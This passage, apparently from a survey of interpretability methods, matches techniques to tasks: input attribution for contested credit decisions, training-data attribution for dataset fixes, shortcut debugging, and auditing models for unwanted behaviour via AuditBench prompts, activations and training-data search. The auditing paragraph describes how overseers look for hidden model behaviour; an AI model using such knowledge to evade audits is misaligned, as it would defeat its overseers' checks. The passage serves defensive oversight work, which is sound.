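Someone contesting a decision needs to know which facts about them led to it and whether correcting one would change the result. Input attribution suits this purpose, for example in notices of refused credit, if its reference point and the way it treats combined factors are appropriate. The most direct check is to correct the disputed fact and run the model again. If the model is small enough, a formal explanation can also prove that certain facts were enough to produce the decision.

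Correcting a dataset calls for training-data attribution. When the problem is a general tendency, such as malice, a concept direction is a better target for attribution than a single output. Retraining on the corrected data then shows whether the correction worked. Rewriting the examples may work better than deleting them, as Luo and colleagues found with refusals.

To debug a model, a developer can start with input scores for many examples, group them, and edit the inputs to confirm any shortcut. The training data may then show where the shortcut came from. Circuit tracing takes much more work, so it makes more sense when the inputs and the data look sound and the fault seems to be in an intermediate step.

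Auditing for unwanted behaviour is the hardest of these tasks, because auditors don't know what to look for. AuditBench supports starting with many varied prompts. Auditors can then read activations and search the training data for ideas about what else to try, as they did in the auditing game. They still have to test each idea on the model's behaviour.
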